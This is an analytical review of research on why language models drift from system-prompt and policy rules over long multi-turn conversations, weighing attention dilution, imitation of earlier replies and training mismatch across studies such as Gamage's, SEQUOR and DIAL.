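Yeran Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models for *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. In each trial, a model investigates a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file with eight rules. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After turn 5, the user only asks the model to continue. At one of six points between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a full report on the incident, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

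The rules are therefore in a file rather than in the system prompt. The file is near the start of the context, as a system prompt is, but a model may treat it as less binding than an operator's instructions.

These are the compliance rates for Mistral Large 3 when Gamage added no extra text:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
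| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. The table supports a narrower claim, because compliance fell much only for the rules against bullet points and code blocks. Compliance with the ban on the first person stayed almost perfect, although the paper rates that rule as equally hard as the ban on bullet points. Qwen 3.5 also failed one of the requirements from the start, including the audit tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth.

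How strongly a rule opposes the model's habits may better separate the rules that fail from those that hold. Bullet points and code blocks suit a detailed technical report, but the model has little reason to write "I" in one. Falling attention could produce this pattern if all eight rules lost influence together and the ones that oppose the strongest habits failed first. Predicting which rules those are would require a separate measure of the model's habits.

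The figures are also less certain than you might expect from the number of trials. Each percentage comes from 30 trials that used the same script, the same tool outputs and the most repeatable setting for generating text, so they are closer to 30 repeats of one conversation than to 30 different conversations.

Other models behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so its failure rate could not rise. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend. Llama 3.3 70B broke a rule in 3% of trials at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B barely drifted, and a hosting service that silently restores the system prompt wouldn't explain that, because the rules were in a file.

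### More text or more relevant text?

Gamage tested whether dilution depends only on the number of tokens, in which case any added text would do about the same harm. The test gave the models 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens of text on cloud computing tasks such as setting up a database. At turn 5, Mistral followed the bullet-point rule in 50% of trials with the descriptions and 73% without them. From turn 10 onwards, the descriptions made no clear difference.

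Token count also doesn't explain how quickly Mistral's compliance fell without the descriptions. The paper's averages suggest that a conversation without them had about 5,000 tokens at turn 10, while one with them had about 12,600 at turn 5. Compliance was almost the same, at 53% and 50%, so five more turns of conversation lowered it about as much as a much larger amount of added text.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also ran a version with neutral padding that described monitoring probes. Averaged over the six depths, the cloud descriptions raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule from 33% to 46% in Gemini and from 19% to 27% in Llama. The padding was over a quarter longer than the cloud descriptions, but it produced only 38% of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama. The text's subject mattered more than its length, at least in these two models. The paper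 has no padding results for Mistral and no rule-by-rule results for Gemini or Llama, so it can't show whether models given the padding would have kept following the bullet-point rule.

In a regression over 4,004 trials, failures rose with the number of tokens and not with the number of turns. This seems to contradict the previous point, but many of the extra tokens were in the cloud descriptions, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

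The result fits the attention account if the cloud descriptions matched the models' queries better than the padding did. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, related passages similarly competed more strongly for attention than repetitive filler. Positional decay is a less likely cause here because software usually puts tool descriptions near the start of the context, where they would not move the policy further from the reply.

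Long conversations don't always cause forgetting. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model by giving them 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the test stopped at turn 142, and the DeepSeek model had them right at turn 200.

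However, at every turn the models had to produce a summary or answer a question that depended on the 12 items, and GPT-4o often restated the items word for word, so the context usually contained a recent copy. The test shows that a model can carry a list forward through a lot of noise, but a system prompt isn't normally repeated like this. Most of the scoring also measured recall. The same models did poorly on single requests with several parts. GPT-4o, for example, wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. A failure late in a conversation is evidence of fading only if the model could follow the instruction at the start.

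Longer input may also reduce accuracy when the model can still find what it needs. Ma and Liu summarise a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which models could retrieve and repeat all the evidence for a problem, but their accuracy still dropped by 14% to 85% as irrelevant material or spacing made the input longer. If the same is true of rules, a model might recite its system prompt perfectly late in a conversation and still apply it badly.

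### New rules work late in a conversation

*SEQUOR* tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using constraints taken from real chats. The constraints were again in user messages, not in a system prompt. When the user gave one constraint at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added the three one at a time. The 63% drop is partly due to the scoring, since a reply had to satisfy one constraint at turn 1 and three at turn 50.

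Some of this decline may have happened because the software deleted old messages when a conversation outgrew the model's context window. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed condition where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old and should still have been in the window.

The most informative condition replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. After each replacement, average accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1, even at turn 41, but then usually fell faster than it had after the first turn.

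Dilution alone predicts nearly the reverse. A constraint introduced late should work poorly from the start and then hardly change. Suppose a 20-token constraint has a logit advantage of 5 in an attention head, and each turn adds 400 tokens. If the constraint is in the first message, its share of the head's attention starts at about 97% and falls to 43% ten turns later. If it is introduced after 16,000 tokens, its share starts at 16% and falls to 13% over the next ten turns.

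Fading attention can still explain this pattern if recency bias is also involved. A new constraint may get a large temporary advantage from being in the latest message. Once that fades, a constraint from turn 41 shares the model's attention with far more text than one from turn 1 did, so compliance should fall more steeply. Imitation could explain the same curve, because by turn 41 the context contains 40 replies that the model wrote without the new constraint. *SEQUOR* didn't vary the replies and the distance separately, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

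### Copying earlier replies

Results for Nemotron Super 120B, one of the models in Gamage's study, point more clearly to imitation. Without extra tool descriptions, it included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5, 83% at turn 10 and 100% at turn 25. The share opening with "STATUS:" rose from 57% to 100%, and the share with the audit tag rose from 43% to 87%. Attention to a policy file from turn 2 should have been falling over these turns, but each correct reply gave the model another example to copy.

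This could also explain why requirements usually outlast prohibitions. If the model must include an incident number, each reply that does so contains the text the next one needs. Avoiding bullet points leaves nothing as specific to copy, and if the model does use them, it then has a format to repeat.

Gamage considers this explanation but gives more weight to dilution, arguing that if imitation kept the model following the requirements, compliance would be high from turn 5, and in Nemotron it wasn't. But at turn 5, the model had written only a few replies it could imitate since reading the rules, so imitation would produce an unsteady start followed by improvement. Gamage acknowledges that the paper can't separate the two causes, and that early violations may have led to later ones.

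Imitation can produce a decline without any change in attention. Let $b$ be the chance that a reply breaks a rule when the previous reply followed it, and $r$ the chance that the model returns to the rule after a breach. If both stay constant, compliance approaches

$$p^*=\frac{r}{r+b}$$

With $b=5\%$ and $r=20\%$, compliance starts at 100%, falls to 95% in the second reply and 82% in the tenth, and then levels off at 80%. If $r$ is 55%, as for the coding agents mentioned earlier, it levels off at 92%. A curve that falls early and then flattens is therefore weak evidence for dilution, even though dilution also has its steepest effect early on.

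Gamage proposes a direct test in which the model is given an edited history where every earlier reply obeys the rules. If the decline comes from the model imitating its earlier breaches, compliance should recover even though the rules are as far back as before. If the cause is fading attention to the rules, the edited replies should help less, particularly with a rule that none of them illustrates.

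*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design with spoken conversations of three to eight turns. Every model received the same recorded user messages and earlier replies, and the researchers scored only its answer to the final message, so its own mistakes couldn't build up. The people who recorded the conversations stopped when a model clearly failed, so the replies before that point had presumably not failed in the same way.

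Many models failed anyway. On the 120 conversations that tested whether they kept following an instruction, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed about 65% and GPT-4o Audio Preview about 28%. Evidently, neither good examples nor a short conversation guarantees that a model will keep following an instruction. These rates are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because Gosai and colleagues selected conversations in which a model had already failed. Some of the instructions also applied only after a particular phrase, so the earlier replies contained no example for the model to imitate.

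### Competing requests

A model can also abandon an instruction because the user asks for something that conflicts with it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly rewrite a passage under fixed constraints, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic style. From the second turn, the user added conflicting requests, first for a slightly more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote.

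In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was given a limit of 130 words and wrote 118 at turn 1, 170 at turn 2 and 160 at turn 3. After a reminder at turn 4, it wrote 125. One extra exchange had added too little text for dilution to be a convincing cause of the first breach, which came immediately after a new request. In Li and colleagues' self-chats, chatbots picked up their partners' instructions, which suggests a similar pull from recent messages.

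Such a pull doesn't always change the model's behavior. When the user in Ma and Liu's test tried to change a project's codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. That contradiction of a stated fact may be easier to detect than a request that makes a formal style slightly harder to maintain.

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1. The difference, $D_t$, fluctuated without a steady upward trend over eight turns. They then fitted

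$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

and found negative values of $b$, which they read as a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium.

The data are consistent with a stable level of disagreement, but they don't show that any force maintains it. If $D_t$ were noise around a fixed average, with no link between turns, $b$ would still be about $-1$, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The fitted value for Llama 3.1 70B was $-1.05$. Rearranged, its equation is $D_{t+1}=15.5-0.05\,D_t$, so the difference at one turn barely helps predict the next.

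Eight turns are also too few to rule out the slower decline that *SEQUOR* found over 50 turns. In a second set of tests, where models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders of the customer's goal reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. Most of the difference remained after the reminders, and much of it may come from models writing differently from GPT-4.1.

Dongre and colleagues also cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Laban and colleagues. Dongre and colleagues summarise it as finding that models' outputs gradually depart from the earlier context, and that the conversation often becomes incoherent or loses its goal. Losing the goal resembles instruction drift, but any of the causes considered here could produce it, including a model's reliance on its own earlier mistakes.

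### Why reminders only partly work

Newer models still drift when they play a character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The system prompt told each model to play a student with ADHD who is talking to a friend about school. After every four messages, four models rated how strongly the latest messages expressed ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54.

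Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 after four messages to 7.6 after 28. It dropped about 8 points between the fourth and eighth messages, then about 2.4 points every four messages. Dilution would produce this pattern of a steep drop followed by a slower one, but so would many other causes.

In another condition, the software restated the entire character description after messages 8, 16 and 24. Each copy was visible for one reply and then removed. The final score was 13.2 instead of 7.6, and the later decline was 35% slower. On average, the score rose by 0.8 points in the stretches that included a copy and fell by 5.2 points in the others.

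So a fresh copy briefly stopped the decline but didn't reverse it. If distance from the description were the only problem, putting the whole text next to the reply should have brought the score back to about 26, much as new constraints restored accuracy in *SEQUOR*. The test somewhat understates the effect of a copy, because each rated stretch contained two of the student's replies and only one was written with the copy in view. Even so, the score after the third copy was half its starting value.

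Part of the decline may not be a failure, because a human student might also score lower near the end. A student who has already told a friend about lost homework and missed deadlines has less reason to bring them up again, and the raters saw only the latest four messages. The friend also asked about details, which could keep the conversation on one subject.

Indirect evidence suggests that models still have access to the character. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which models kept answering consistently when asked directly about their character, while its traits faded from their ordinary conversation. On that evidence, the models could still read the description but used it less when nothing in the conversation called for it.

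Instructions about particular behaviour worked much better. A separate model compared recent ratings with the first ones and wrote a short correction, for example to show more restlessness in the current situation. This slowed the later decline by 87%, and the final score was 18.9. The correction targeted the same items that the raters scored, so it partly coached the model for the test. Still, the result fits the idea that the difficulty is turning a general description into behaviour that suits the moment.

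Leins and colleagues also summarise two other papers from 2026. Patel and colleagues argue, in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, that transformers can't increase their focus on a task as interference grows. In their account, attention fails because of competing content rather than length or distance. Robinette and colleagues found that compliance fell as conversations grew longer in several model designs. They improved it by up to 79% with remedies that included repeating the instructions, summarising the conversation and giving instructions a separate attention pathway. Repetition and summaries change more than attention, so the improvement doesn't identify a single cause.

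### An instruction the conversation can't crowd out

*DIAL* (2026) challenges the attention account more directly. It describes a way to make a model follow an instruction without putting it in the conversation. A small add-on network reads the instruction separately and stores the resulting hidden states. At every token, the network uses them to adjust the model's hidden state in one layer, pushing the output towards the instruction.

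The add-on has its own attention step, which covers only the instruction and the 16 most recent adjusted states. If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token instruction would get 20/36 of it, or 56%, in both the first turn and the hundredth. Xiang's boosts tried to offset dilution inside the model, whereas this design keeps the conversation from diluting the add-on's attention to the instruction.

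The test used Gemma-2-9B and 100 concepts that the replies had to express, such as a theme or a style. For each concept, the model answered ten requests in one conversation, and two other models scored how well each reply expressed it, from 0 to 2:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first user message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

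With no instruction, the score was 0.16, so by turn 10 the written instruction had almost no effect left. Steering kept more of its effect but still lost over half of its score. When the model answered the same requests separately, steering scored 0.65 higher on average than in turns 2 to 10, so the requests themselves didn't cause the loss. Imitation doesn't explain it either, since the first replies expressed the concept well and copying them should have led to more of the same.

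The comparison with the written instruction is harder to interpret than it looks, because the instruction came in the same message as the first request and the model may reasonably have applied it to that request alone. That would explain why the score fell by more than half after one turn. A system prompt more clearly applies to the whole conversation. When the user repeated the instruction in every message, the score at turn 10 was 1.27, not far below the score at turn 1.

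The decline under steering doesn't have this problem, and it is hard to explain by attention to the prompt alone. If attention to the prompt were the only cause, constant access to the instruction should give constant adherence. But the layers above the adjusted one still attend to the conversation, and their output can work against the adjustment. The add-on also chooses each adjustment from the model's current hidden state. It was trained only on single exchanges, so hidden states from the middle of a conversation may have been unlike any in its training.

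The researchers tested this last possibility by putting one to four unrelated turns, of 200 to 700 tokens each, before half of the training requests. With this training, the steered model's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without it. The add-on's design, training objective and data were otherwise the same, so the experiment is good evidence that a mismatch between training and use caused much of the loss.

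Longer training contexts were not enough without continued access to the instruction. *DIAL* also describes fine-tuning a model to read the concept from a short line at the start of its reply. When that line appeared only in the first reply, the model trained on longer contexts still lost the concept from turn 2 onward and scored 0.12 overall at turn 10. The earlier turns in its training were unrelated to the instruction, so it was never trained to carry a concept from one reply to the next.

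Ordinary chat models could have the same weakness if their training contains few long conversations in which one early instruction applies throughout, as Li and colleagues suspected. *DIAL* doesn't test this directly, because the improvement came from retraining the add-on while Gemma's weights stayed fixed. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a chat model on the same instructions, one with short conversations and one with long ones, and measuring how well each copy follows the prompt and how much attention it gives it. If the copy trained on long conversations drifted less while its attention to the prompt fell just as much, training would explain the difference better than attention.
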